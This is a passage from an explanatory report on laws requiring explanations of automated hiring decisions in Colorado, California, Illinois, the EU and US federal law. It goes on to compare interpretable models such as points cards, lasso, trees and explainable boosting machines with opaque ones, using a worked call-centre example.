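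Two further complaints concern the burden of compliance. The October draft required employers to name each source of personal data, including sources further up a vendor's supply chain, while the statute mentions only "types, categories, and sources". An employer that scores its own tests and interviews could comply in one sentence. An employer might struggle if it buys profiles from a vendor that bought them from data brokers, although its applicants also have the strongest reason to want the names. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other businesses also pressed for more time. The Chamber proposed at least twelve months. The state offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", and that promise would not bind it later. The complaint is fair, given the six weeks between the adoption of the rules and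 the start date, even if the court's order has eased the pressure for now.

Consumer advocates have the opposite worry. In comments with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) welcomed the October draft as a positive step but warned that companies could use some of its provisions to evade responsibility. EPIC's counsel Kara Williams testified that many of the draft rules would let companies "continue to avoid responsibility".

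The statute partly supports that view. Employers may withhold trade secrets from an applicant if they disclose that they are doing so, and unlike in the EU, no court or regulator has to weigh the claim first. Employers must offer human review only where it is commercially reasonable, and an applicant who gets no notice cannot sue for one. An employer that is confident it can rebut the presumption may also decide that the law does not apply and send no notice. The applicant then never learns that there was a score to question, and the Attorney General is unlikely to hear of it. Requiring employers to keep their rebuttal evidence for every such decision would help, and it would add little burden for honest employers, who need the same evidence to defend themselves.

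### California and Illinois

California's privacy regulator has written rules on automated decisions, which also take effect on 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them with Colorado's. California's rules bind only businesses that the state's privacy law already covers, such as those with annual revenue above roughly $28 million, and apply only when a business uses a tool's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. For human involvement to count, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The call centre's automatic cut-off would fall under the rules. If a trained recruiter properly considered every application, California's rules would not apply, but Colorado's might, because the recruiter would have seen the score.

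Where the rules do apply, they require more explanation than Colorado's statute. Before it collects the data, the business must describe which kinds of personal information affect the output, what the output is, how the business uses it and what part a human plays. Afterwards, the applicant can ask how the tool processed their information, what the output was and how it affected the decision. Zweifel-Keegan includes the tool's parameters in what the applicant can ask for. For the call centre, these are three weights. For a large ensemble, they might be hundreds of thousands of numbers from which an applicant would learn nothing, so a post-hoc explanation would probably serve the rule's purpose better.

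People can normally opt out of such a decision, unless the business lets them appeal to a human who can overturn it. In hiring, the employer also does not have to offer the opt-out if it uses the tool solely to assess the applicant's ability to do the job, and if the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. A validation study that found a correlation between the tool's scores and supervisors' ratings would support the claim that the tool works. A model that predicts whether people will stay a year is harder to fit into this exception, because staying is not obviously part of the ability to answer calls. The notice and the right of access still apply under the exception.

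California's civil-rights rules on automated systems took effect on 1 October 2025. According to the law firm Seyfarth, they mainly confirm that existing discrimination law applies to these systems, including those that only assist a human decision. The rules do not give rejected applicants a right to reasons, but they require employers to keep records for four years, and those records would be important in a lawsuit.

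Illinois has two relevant statutes. The Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, which dates from 2020, applies when an employer asks applicants to record video interviews and uses AI to analyse them. Before the interview, the employer must explain how the AI works and what general types of characteristics it evaluates, and must get the applicant's consent. A general description is enough, and the employer does not have to explain individual results. Since 1 January 2026, an amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act has also required employers to give notice when they use AI in recruitment, hiring and other employment decisions. The amendment bans AI that has a discriminatory effect and bans the use of zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. A formula that added 0.10 for certain zip codes would therefore probably break Illinois law, even if the company published it. New York City's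 law focuses instead on auditing hiring tools for group differences.

### Federal law and the lawsuits

No federal statute gives American job applicants a general right to know why a model rejected them. Under federal law, employers mostly give such explanations in court. Lenders, however, must give the "principal reasons" when they refuse credit, and Colorado's August draft used the same phrase.

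Title VII lets applicants challenge a hiring procedure that has an adverse impact (also called disparate impact), even if the employer did not intend it. The employer must then show that the procedure is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Applicants normally have to identify the particular practice that caused the difference, but if they show that the elements of the decision process cannot be separated for analysis, the court may treat the whole process as one practice. An employer therefore cannot avoid a challenge by using a model whose elements cannot be separated. It would have to defend the entire model, and if it could not explain what the model scores, its defense would depend on the strength of its validity study.

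The government has largely stopped bringing such cases. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement the lowest possible priority, and the EEOC moved to close complaints based on disparate impact alone. The Justice Department's 2026 opinion against the Uniform Guidelines continued this policy. But the executive branch cannot repeal Title VII, and applicants and states can still sue. An employer that stopped validating its models would be relying on a policy that the next administration could reverse, and its earlier hiring decisions might still be open to challenge then.

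In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley sued Workday for discrimination based on race, age and disability after applying for more than 100 jobs with employers that used its software and getting none of them. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated the rejection of applicants to its software. In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for a collective claim by applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling found that the software discriminated, but this kind of private litigation exposes a vendor to demands for evidence about its model that no individual applicant could have made. The vendor may have to explain to a court a method it once told customers was secret.

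In *Kistler v. Eightfold*, filed in California in January 2026, two applicants are suing Eightfold, whose software rates how well candidates match a job. They argue that the ratings are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the 1970 law that covers background checks. If they are right, an employer would need an applicant's permission before getting the rating. Before rejecting the applicant because of the rating, the employer would have to provide a copy of it and a summary of the applicant's rights, and the applicant could dispute errors. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took a similar view of algorithmic hiring scores in 2024 but withdrew that guidance in 2025, so the plaintiffs have to base their argument on the statute itself.

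If they won, applicants would gain disclosure more than explanation. An applicant who received a report with the score 0.12 and three correct results could confirm that nobody had mixed up the files, but would still not know how the results had produced the score. But applicants would receive the report before they were rejected, when a correction could still get them the job. Colorado's statute does not give them that chance. Under Colorado's August draft, an employer that used a consumer report to choose 10 interviewees from 87 applicants could send the other 77 the federal notice, provided it added the information Colorado requires about the tool and the applicant's rights.

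### Whether any law prescribes a kind of model

None of these laws requires employers to use an interpretable model. They differ in how much employers must explain and in whether a post-hoc explanation would have to be accurate enough to withstand a challenge.

| Law | Who explains to whom | When | What they must explain | Could a post-hoc explanation satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Employer (or a vendor responsible for the score) to applicant | On request, normally within a month | The procedure and principles actually applied to the applicant's data | Yes, if it is intelligible and accurate |
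| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Vendor to employer | When it supplies the system, from 2 December 2027 | How to interpret and oversee the output | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Employer to applicant | On request, from 2 December 2027 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Probably, if it identifies the right elements |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Employer to applicant | Within 30 days of the decision, from 1 January 2027 | The decision and the tool's role in it (the August draft added principal reasons) | Yes, and the draft required accuracy |
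| California privacy rules | Employer to applicant | Before collecting data and on request, from 1 January 2027 | How the tool processed the data, its output and its effect on the decision | Probably |
| Illinois video interview law | Employer to applicant | Before the interview, since 2020 | How the AI works and the general types of characteristics it evaluates | Yes, and a general description is enough |
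| Fair Credit Reporting Act, if scores are consumer reports | Employer to applicant | Before the rejection | The report itself and the applicant's rights | The employer need not explain the model |

Some laws rule out particular inputs or uses. Illinois restricts the use of zip codes, and since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned most systems that infer emotions in the workplace. The European Commission's guidance extends that ban to recruitment, so a call centre in the EU could not score how cheerful applicants sounded on a simulated call, even if anyone could read the scoring formula.

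Using an interpretable model also does not exempt an employer from explaining its decisions, because Colorado's law and the GDPR cover even a simple weighted sum. The AI Act may cover fewer of these models, because its definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. The Act would probably not apply if managers had chosen the call centre's weights themselves, but a statistical procedure derived them from data, so whether it applies is less certain.

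An employer that uses an interpretable model can prove its explanation of a score. If an applicant in Vienna disputes that explanation, the company can settle the dispute quickly by showing the data-protection authority the three terms used to calculate the score. If the model were opaque, the company would have to defend both the score and the method used to explain it. An opaque model is therefore riskier and more expensive to use, particularly for a small employer that depends on its vendor for the evidence. Using one is still lawful, and an employer could reasonably accept the extra burden if the model predicted job performance much better.

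## Models whose workings can be read directly

An employer that doesn't want to defend an opaque model can choose from several kinds of interpretable model. The simplest adds up test scores, and the most complex fits a separate curve to each predictor. More complex models can capture more of the relation between predictors and performance, but they need more data and take longer to read.

### Unit weights

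The simplest model standardises each predictor and adds up the results:

score = W + I + C

The call-centre applicant would get 0.8 - 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.5. Psychologists call these unit weights, because every predictor has a weight of 1. The employer needs no performance data to set them. It only has to pick sensible predictors and know that more of each is better.

Dawes made the classic case for unit weights in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), arguing that people are good at choosing predictors but bad at combining them, and that even a crude formula fixes the second problem. In one example, three predictors with weights fitted to past data correlated 0.38 with faculty ratings of graduate students outside the fitting sample. With equal weights, they correlated 0.48. Weights fitted to a small group partly reflect chance, and Dawes argued that they need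 at least 15 to 20 people per predictor to do better than equal weights on new cases. The call centre would need 45 to 60 rated employees for its three predictors, but a company with 40 predictors would need 600 to 800.

Unit weights treat all predictors as equally important, which often lowers validity only slightly. If the call centre's predictors are uncorrelated, unit weights have a validity of about 0.32, against 0.34 for the fitted weights. Yu and Kuncel's *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency* (2020) reports validities of 0.19, 0.33 and 0.22 for unit weights in three samples of candidates for management jobs, and 0.25, 0.40 and 0.30 for fitted weights. Fitting and testing the latter on the same candidates inflates their validities.

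The loss of accuracy is more serious when a weak predictor gets as much weight as a strong one. *Effects of predictor weighting methods on incremental validity* examines when unit weighting cancels the benefit of adding a second predictor. The call centre is an example. The work sample alone has a validity of 0.25. Adding the conscientiousness questionnaire with equal weight leaves validity at just under 0.25, so the company would be paying for a questionnaire that didn't improve its predictions. With the fitted weights, the questionnaire raises validity to 0.27.

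### Linear and logistic regression

Linear regression estimates a weight for each predictor from data:

predicted performance = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₚxₚ

The x's are the predictors, the b's are their weights, and b₀ is a constant. The usual method, least squares, finds the weights that minimize the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual ratings. The call centre's formula is a linear regression with a constant of 0. Each weight is the change in predicted performance when that predictor rises by one unit and the others stay the same.

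Logistic regression does the same job for a yes-or-no criterion, such as whether someone stays a year. It adds up weighted predictors to get a total z and converts z to a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Suppose the company found that

z = 0.8 + 0.3I + 0.5C

For our applicant, z is 0.8 - 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.75, which gives a 68% chance of staying. The weights are harder to interpret than in linear regression, because the same weight changes the probability by different amounts for different people. An extra standard deviation of conscientiousness raises an average applicant's chance from 69% to 79%, but would add only two percentage points for somebody already at 95%.

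Both models assume that each predictor has the same effect at every level and for everyone. They also let strengths make up for weaknesses, so they cannot express a minimum requirement. An analyst can add a term such as C² to capture a curve, or W × I to capture an interaction, where the effect of one predictor depends on another. But the analyst has to think of those terms first, and once C and C² are both in the formula, no single weight measures the effect of conscientiousness.

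### Lasso and elastic net

With dozens of predictors, least squares gives nearly all of them some weight, including the useless ones. The lasso, which Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, introduced, penalises large weights so that many of them end up at exactly 0. It minimises

Σ(actual rating - predicted rating)² + λ(|b₁| + |b₂| + … + |bₚ|)

where the first sum runs over the employees in the data. If λ is 0, this is ordinary regression. A larger λ makes the weights smaller. When the predictors are uncorrelated, the lasso takes the same amount off the size of every weight and stops at 0. If that amount were 0.12, the call centre's weights of 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10 would become 0.13, 0.08 and 0, and the company could drop the questionnaire. Analysts usually choose λ by cross-validation: they fit the model on part of the data, test it on the rest, and keep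 the value that predicts best.

A person reads a lasso model like any other regression, only with fewer terms. However, a weight of 0 does not prove that a predictor is irrelevant. If interviewers rate patience and listening separately and the two ratings are highly correlated, the lasso tends to keep only one of them, more or less arbitrarily. An applicant who heard that patience "does not count" would have an accurate account of the formula and a misleading one of the job. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, proposed adding a second penalty:

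Σ(actual rating - predicted rating)² + λ₁(|b₁| + … + |bₚ|) + λ₂(b₁² + … + bₚ²)

The squared term pushes highly correlated predictors towards similar weights, so they tend to enter or leave the model together. This makes the formula longer but easier to defend, because it is less likely to count listening while leaving out a closely related trait such as patience.

The lasso's choice of predictors is also uncertain. Tibshirani applied the lasso to data on men with prostate cancer, and it kept three of eight predictors. When he refitted the model to 200 resampled versions of the data, only two of the three had 90% intervals that excluded 0. An employer with a few hundred employees and fifty predictors should expect at least as much doubt about which predictors belong in the model.

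### Points cards

A points card replaces the weights with small whole numbers. Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017), in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, give a simple recipe. Select a few predictors, fit a regression with a lasso penalty, then rescale and round the weights:

points = round(M × weight ÷ largest weight)

M is the most points any predictor can have. With M = 5, the call centre's weights of 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10 become 5, 4 and 2.

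| Predictor | Points per standard deviation | Applicant's result | Applicant's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work sample | 5 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| Structured interview | 4 | -0.5 | -2.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Total | | | 2.4 |

Rounding changed nothing here, because the original weights were already in the ratio 5:4:2. Each point is worth 0.05 of predicted performance, so the applicant's score of 0.12 becomes 2.4 points, which is 6.2 short of the cut-off of 8.6 points (0.43). A recruiter can work out from the card that the applicant would have reached the cut-off with a simulated call about 1.24 standard deviations better, or an interview about 1.55 standard deviations better.

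Coarser rounding can do more damage. With M = 3 the points are 3, 2 and 1, and validity hardly changes, but with M = 1 they are 1, 1 and 0, so conscientiousness no longer counts towards the score. Jung and colleagues tested the method on 22 public datasets, none of them about hiring, and found that whole-number weights from -3 to 3 ranked cases almost as well as the unrounded weights.

Most published cards go further and give points for yes-or-no conditions. One card doctors use to assess stroke risk gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or over, and two for an earlier stroke. The total is easy to calculate, but yes-or-no conditions discard information when the underlying measure is continuous. If the call centre recorded only whether each applicant was above or below average on each predictor, the best possible weights would have a validity of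 about 0.27 instead of 0.34.

Rounding after the fact can also spoil calibration, so that people with a predicted 70% chance of staying might stay only 60% of the time. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) shows this problem and presents a method, RiskSLIM, that searches directly for the best card with small whole numbers and few predictors. When the search finishes, it proves that no other card under the same limits fits the data better. If that card is still poor, the employer knows that the limits are too strict for the data and that a better search would not help. The search can be slow, so *FasterRisk* (2022) first finds many good models with unrounded weights and then rounds them.

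Recent work has made these cards more useful for hiring, although nearly all of it comes from medicine. *RegScore* (Grzeszczyk, Szczepański and colleagues, 2025) extends them to continuous outcomes, such as a supervisor's rating, and drops the requirement for whole numbers. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) fits the card according to how useful the resulting decisions are, which suits an employer that cares only about who ends up above the cut-off. Some designers prefer one point per item so that people can add up scores in their heads, but *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) argues that unequal points are fine when software adds them up, as it nearly always does in hiring.

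A card loses most of its appeal when it gets too long to read, even if the extra conditions make it more accurate. Grzeszczyk and colleagues predicted blood pressure in the lungs with a correlation of 0.63 using five conditions and 0.70 using fifty. The longer card did about as well as a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees).

### Short trees and rule lists

To build a single decision tree, the standard procedure tries every predictor and every threshold, picks the split that most reduces the prediction error, and repeats the process within each resulting group. Everybody in a final group gets the same score. Suppose the call centre's tree first tests whether the work sample is above 0.5 and then whether the interview is above average. Under the earlier assumptions, it would sort the 1,000 applicants like this:

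| Work sample | Interview | Predicted performance | Applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | Above average | 0.44 | 154 |
| Above 0.5 | Average or below | 0.13 | 154 |
| 0.5 or below | Above average | 0.03 | 346 |
| 0.5 or below | Average or below | -0.29 | 346 |

Our applicant is in the second group, and the reason is easy to explain. The applicant did well enough on the simulated call but not in the interview.

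The tree handles gradual effects badly. The best group has 154 people for 100 jobs, so the company needs some other way to choose among them. An applicant with a good interview gains 0.41 by moving from 0.49 to 0.51 on the work sample, but gains nothing more from a higher score. This tree's validity would be about 0.25. More splits would raise that, but a tree with 60 final groups is no longer easy to read.

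A rule list is a chain of if-then statements in which the first one that applies sets the score. Written this way, the same tree could begin: "If the work sample is 0.5 or below and the interview is not above average, predict -0.29; otherwise, if the interview is not above average, predict 0.13." The second rule applies only to people whose work sample is above 0.5, although read alone it seems to cover everyone whose interview is not above average. Someone reading the tenth rule has to remember that the previous nine did not apply.

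Two trees of the same size can also differ in how easy they are to follow. *The Price of Interpretability* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) compares two trees that classify irises, each with three splits and two errors. The first split separates the species well in the first tree, but in the second it separates them badly and makes sense only after the later splits. People read trees from the top, so the first tree is easier to understand.

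Rules suit minimum requirements, such as a legally required licence. *Integrating Explainable AI (XAI) and NCA-Validated Clustering* (2026) describes a recruitment model that rejects anyone who fails a mandatory rule, then uses a classifier to sort the remaining candidates into those to interview and those to hold in reserve. Logistic regression gave the most stable results, but this does not show that the model picks good employees, because the classifiers learned from groups that another algorithm had formed without data on job performance.

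### Generalized additive models

A generalized additive model, or GAM, replaces each weight with a curve:

predicted performance = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

The procedure learns each function f from the data. A person can read the model from one graph per predictor, and an applicant's score is still a sum of separate terms. Linear regression is the special case in which every graph is a straight line.

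Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that conscientiousness (C) helps call-centre agents only up to a point. The curve might rise by 0.15 per standard deviation until C reaches 0.5 and then stay flat. The best straight line through it has a slope of about 0.10, which is the weight in the regression.

| Conscientiousness (C) | -2 | -1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | -0.20 | -0.10 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
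| GAM curve | -0.27 | -0.12 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The applicant's conscientiousness now adds 0.06 instead of 0.02, which raises the total from 0.12 to 0.16. The line adds 0.10 more for an extremely conscientious applicant (C = 2) than for a fairly conscientious one (C = 1), although the two would perform equally well. The GAM adds the same amount for both. A curve can therefore make individual scores fairer, but here it would improve validity by less than 0.003, because conscientiousness has a small effect and the line is close to the curve for most people.

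Statisticians introduced GAMs in the 1980s and usually fitted smooth curves. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a version from 2019, builds each curve from many tiny decision trees. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026), which applies the method to ground movement in earthquakes, describes how the model is trained. It starts by predicting the average for everyone. It then fits a small tree to the remaining errors using only one predictor, adds a small fraction of that tree to the prediction, recalculates the errors, and moves on to the next predictor, cycling through all of them many times. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) explains that the order of the predictors hardly matters because each step is small.

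The finished model may contain thousands of trees, but it is much easier to read than an ordinary tree ensemble because each tree uses only one predictor. All the trees for conscientiousness, for example, add up to a single graph. The software then shifts each graph so that its average is 0, as in the table above.

#### Pairs of predictors

An EBM can also include terms for pairs of predictors, each shown as a coloured grid instead of a curve. A term for the work sample and the interview, for example, might show that a good interview matters more for people who did well on the work sample. Thirty predictors make 435 possible pairs, so the procedure ranks them by how much of the remaining error they explain and keeps only a few, as *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) describes. Terms for three predictors are possible, but *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) notes that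 the software leaves them out of its graphs of the whole model. An employer that wants a readable model should therefore avoid them.

Pair terms make the explanation of a single score less certain. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) warns that there may be more than one way to divide the prediction between single and pair terms. For example, these two formulas always give the same score:

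0.25W + 0.20I + 0.05(W + 1)(I + 1)

0.05 + 0.30W + 0.25I + 0.05WI

Our applicant's interview lowered the score by 0.10 under the first convention, not counting the pair term, and by 0.125 under the second. Neither figure is wrong, so the company should choose one convention before it sends out explanations, or report the combined effect of both predictors.

#### Constraints and corrections

The curves can also follow noise. Among 150 employees, only three or four would be more than two standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, and one harsh supervisor could bend the end of the curve downwards. Ordinary regression comes with standard errors that show how uncertain each weight is. To get the equivalent for EBMs, analysts have had to refit the model many times, which makes it hard to know which predictors matter. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (Fang,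 Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a faster method that averages the trees instead of adding them up. Until tools like this are common, a buyer should ask the vendor for uncertainty bands and distrust any bump in a curve that lacks them.

A monotonic constraint prevents a curve from ever falling (or from ever rising). If the work-sample curve is constrained never to fall, the company can promise that a better simulated call never lowers anybody's score, provided the constraint also covers any pair terms that include the work sample. Constraints suit predictors whose direction of effect the job analysis already supports. They can also hide a real effect, such as extremely conscientious agents spending too long on each call, so an analyst should also fit the model without the constraint and compare the two.

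Experts can also edit the model directly. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) proposes fitting the most accurate EBM first and then letting experts remove or add terms, even if this makes the model somewhat less accurate. An employer could likewise remove a curve that nobody can justify from the job analysis. It would then have to revalidate the edited model and record who changed it and why.

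### When a readable formula misleads

A short formula can still mislead people. The most common cause is correlation between predictors. Bertsimas and colleagues predict children's ages from height and weight, which have a correlation of 0.9. The best formula has a coefficient of 2.12 for height and -0.94 for weight, although heavier children are older on average. The negative sign means that among children of the same height, the lighter ones tend to be older.

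The same thing can happen in an interview. Suppose ratings of listening and patience correlate 0.30 and 0.20 with performance and 0.80 with each other. Regression gives listening a weight of 0.39 and patience a weight of -0.11. An applicant who read that their patience had lowered their score would reasonably think the scoring made no sense. Adding patience to listening also raises validity only from 0.300 to 0.307. The company could drop patience, average the two ratings, or require every weight to be positive.

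A more obvious problem is that a model can be too long to read. A regression with 300 predictors explains a score as exactly as one with three, but the five largest terms in an applicant's score may account for only a small part of it, and nobody will read the other 295. By Dawes's rule, estimating all 300 weights well would also require data on 4,500 to 6,000 rated employees.

Sometimes a person can read a model's formula but can't understand its predictors. A vendor might use a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on text, to convert each written answer into several hundred numbers, and then fit a linear regression to those numbers. The buyer can see the weight on the 47th number but can't learn anything about the job from it. Buyers should therefore ask the vendor to define each predictor in words a recruiter would understand before they accept that a model is interpretable.

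Weights that change from person to person are harder to spot. Grzeszczyk and colleagues also trained a neural network that uses a patient's heart scans and records to produce a separate linear formula for that patient. They call the predictions interpretable. The final sum is easy to follow, but no one can read from the network why one patient's age counts for more than another's. A hiring model built this way could give two applicants different scores for identical test results because the network had assigned them different weights.

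Small trees are easy to read, but a slightly different set of employees might have produced a different tree. At the call centre, the work sample predicts performance a little better than the interview (0.25 against 0.20). In about a third of samples of 150 employees, the interview would appear to predict better by chance, and the tree would then usually test it first. With 1,000 employees, this would still happen in roughly one sample in eight. A regression would change much less, because its weights can shift slightly, whereas a tree's first split uses only one predictor. An analyst can check how stable the tree is by refitting it to many resampled versions of the data. If the first split keeps changing, the company should not tell applicants that the interview is "the first thing we look at" as though this were a fact about the job.

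Only the sample size for regression in the table below comes from Dawes. The others are rough judgements, and an employer with unreliable performance ratings would need more people.

| Model | Data it suits | Employees needed to fit it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit weights | A few predictors of similar strength and known direction | None, though checking validity still takes a study | Applicants, recruiters and courts |
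| Linear or logistic regression | Predictors with roughly straight-line effects and little overlap | At least 15 to 20 per predictor | Recruiters with some help, and validation psychologists |
| Lasso | Many predictors, most of them probably useless | Several hundred | Validation psychologists, and recruiters if few predictors remain |
| Elastic net | Many predictors that overlap | Several hundred | Mostly validation psychologists |
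| Points card | Yes-or-no facts, or a few test scores | About as many as regression | Applicants and recruiters |
| Short tree or rule list | Minimum requirements, or effects that depend on each other | A thousand or more, unless experts write the rules | Applicants and recruiters |
| GAM or EBM | Numerical predictors with curved effects | A thousand or more, including enough people with extreme scores | Validation psychologists, and applicants if someone puts their own terms into words |

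## How to test whether an opaque model predicts better

An employer that considers only interpretable models may predict less accurately, equally well or even better, depending on the job, the predictors and how many employees have performance ratings. Theory shows when to expect a loss of accuracy, but measuring the loss requires comparing interpretable and opaque models on the same people. A difference large enough to matter can still be too small to detect in the data most employers hold.

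### Interpretability as a constraint

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, treat a demand for interpretability as a constraint on which models a learning procedure may choose. They don't define interpretability and assume only that somebody can say whether each model is acceptable. The best acceptable model can't beat the best model overall, but an employer gets the model the procedure picks using a limited sample of data, rather than either of these.

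The error of a fitted model therefore has two parts. Approximation error is the error that even the best model of the permitted kind would make. Estimation error is what the fitted model adds because chance patterns in the sample misled the procedure. A constraint can raise approximation error and can never lower it. It often lowers estimation error, because a simpler model has fewer ways to fit chance patterns. Some invented figures for the call centre show how the balance can change with the amount of data:

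| Model | Validity of the best possible version | Validity when fitted to 150 employees | Validity when fitted to 5,000 employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Tree ensemble | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.36 |

With 150 employees, the constraint improves validity by 0.05. With 5,000, it costs 0.02.

This argument assumes that the flexible model learns everything from the employer's own data, which is no longer always true. A tabular foundation model is a neural network already trained on many other tables, often artificial ones. It predicts outcomes in a new table from the rows with known outcomes, without further training. In *TabArena*, a public benchmark of 51 datasets, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) found that these models performed best on small datasets, even without tuning. An employer with little data can therefore no longer assume that the simpler model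 will predict better. However, the benchmark excludes datasets with fewer than 500 training rows, and many employers have fewer rated employees than that.

### Many models that predict about equally well

Kurosawa's film *Rashomon* tells the story of a crime through four conflicting accounts. The statistician Leo Breiman borrowed the title for a common situation in data analysis, in which many different models fit the same data about equally well. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as every model f under consideration for which

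L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ

where L is the error on the training data, f̂ is the model with the smallest error, and θ is the extra error the analyst will accept.

The call centre can find several such models by hand if it measures them by validity instead of error. Its original weights, in the ratio 5:4:2, have a validity of 0.335. Weights of 3:2:1 have a validity of 0.334, 2:2:1 has 0.333, and 2:1:1 has 0.327. If the call centre accepts a loss of 0.01 in validity, it can use any of them. The choice still affects individual applicants. The applicant who ranks about 360th under the original weights would rank about 395th under 2:2:1 and about 300th under 2:1:1.

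As Fazelpour points out in *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), requiring an interpretable model reduces accuracy only if the set of models that predict about as well as the best one contains no interpretable model. For most problems, nobody can list every model in this set, but comparing standard methods gives a hint about its size. Semenova, Rudin and Parr found that when the set is large, most standard methods perform about equally well. If a regression, a tree ensemble and a neural network all reach similar validity, it is probably worth searching for an interpretable model.

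### Rudin's argument and the objections to it

Cynthia Rudin has made the best-known case that a search for an interpretable model of comparable accuracy usually succeeds. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She argues that limited data leave many models nearly tied in accuracy. If those models are varied enough, a simpler model can probably approximate at least one of them and so be nearly as accurate as the best.

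Rudin's examples come mostly from criminal justice and credit. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict rearrest, is based on more than 130 factors. Three if-then rules about age, sex and earlier offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS on data from one Florida county. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build an opaque model and then explain it, and interpretable models predicted just as well.

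In 2018 Rudin limited the claim mainly to structured data with meaningful features, which would include the call centre's three test scores but not raw recordings of calls. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) adds that the outcome should be noisy, meaning that cases with identical predictors can turn out differently. For example, two agents with the same test scores may perform very differently, while a photograph of a chair always shows a chair.

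Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* why noise should favor simpler models. Noise makes a model's results vary more from sample to sample, so a flexible model does worse on new cases than on the data it learned from. An analyst who checks for this will switch to simpler models, and a larger share of those will be nearly as good as the best one. When they added noise to real datasets, cross-validation chose shallower decision trees.

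This argument seems to fit job performance well, because a validity of 0.30 leaves 91% of the variation unexplained, though some of that variation may be a pattern that a weighted sum cannot express rather than noise. Noise also distorts a flexible model less as the sample grows, so a vendor with 100,000 rated employees might find a real gain that a company with 300 could not.

The argument also does not guarantee that a simple model exists. Semenova, Rudin and Parr can prove that one does only under assumptions about how closely simple functions approximate complex ones. Even if a simple model exists, finding it may be impractical. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a short logical formula that no efficient procedure is likely to find, although a much longer formula that makes the same predictions is easy to learn.

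A further objection is that "simple" can mean different things. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin co-wrote, says that interpretability does not generally reduce accuracy, but that sparsity, meaning the use of very few terms, nearly always does, especially when the model is tiny. Rudin's interpretable models include generalized additive models and carefully optimised trees. An employer who needs a five-line points card for applicants may have to accept lower accuracy, even if a readable model with thirty curves would be as accurate as an opaque one.

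Readable models also need more explaining than their supporters sometimes suggest. *No silver bullet* points out that a person who reads an explanation off a tree or rule list may include many conditions that made no difference to the decision. This weakens the case for giving up any accuracy for interpretability, though a computer can quickly remove the redundant conditions from a tree.

Evidence from other fields suggests that opaque models often predict better, but only slightly. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) measured how often a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a negative one. Averaged over real datasets, opaque models did so 91.7% of the time, an additive model with one curve per predictor 90.0%, and a linear model 88.3%. The curves closed half the gap between the linear and opaque models, and the paper attributes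 the rest to interactions between predictors. Adding terms for a few pairs of predictors to the additive model might recover some of the remaining gap. These outcomes were much easier to predict than job performance, so if Rudin is right about noise, the gap in hiring should be smaller.

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. But 90% of a validity of 0.33 is about 0.30, and for a large employer the difference of 0.03 could be worth a lot of money.

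### A fair comparison

Both models must use the same predictors and the same criterion for the same people. Suppose a vendor's tree ensemble uses speaking speed as well as the call centre's three predictors. If it beats the weighted sum, the improvement may come from the extra predictor rather than the more complex model. The company can find out by adding speaking speed to the weighted sum.

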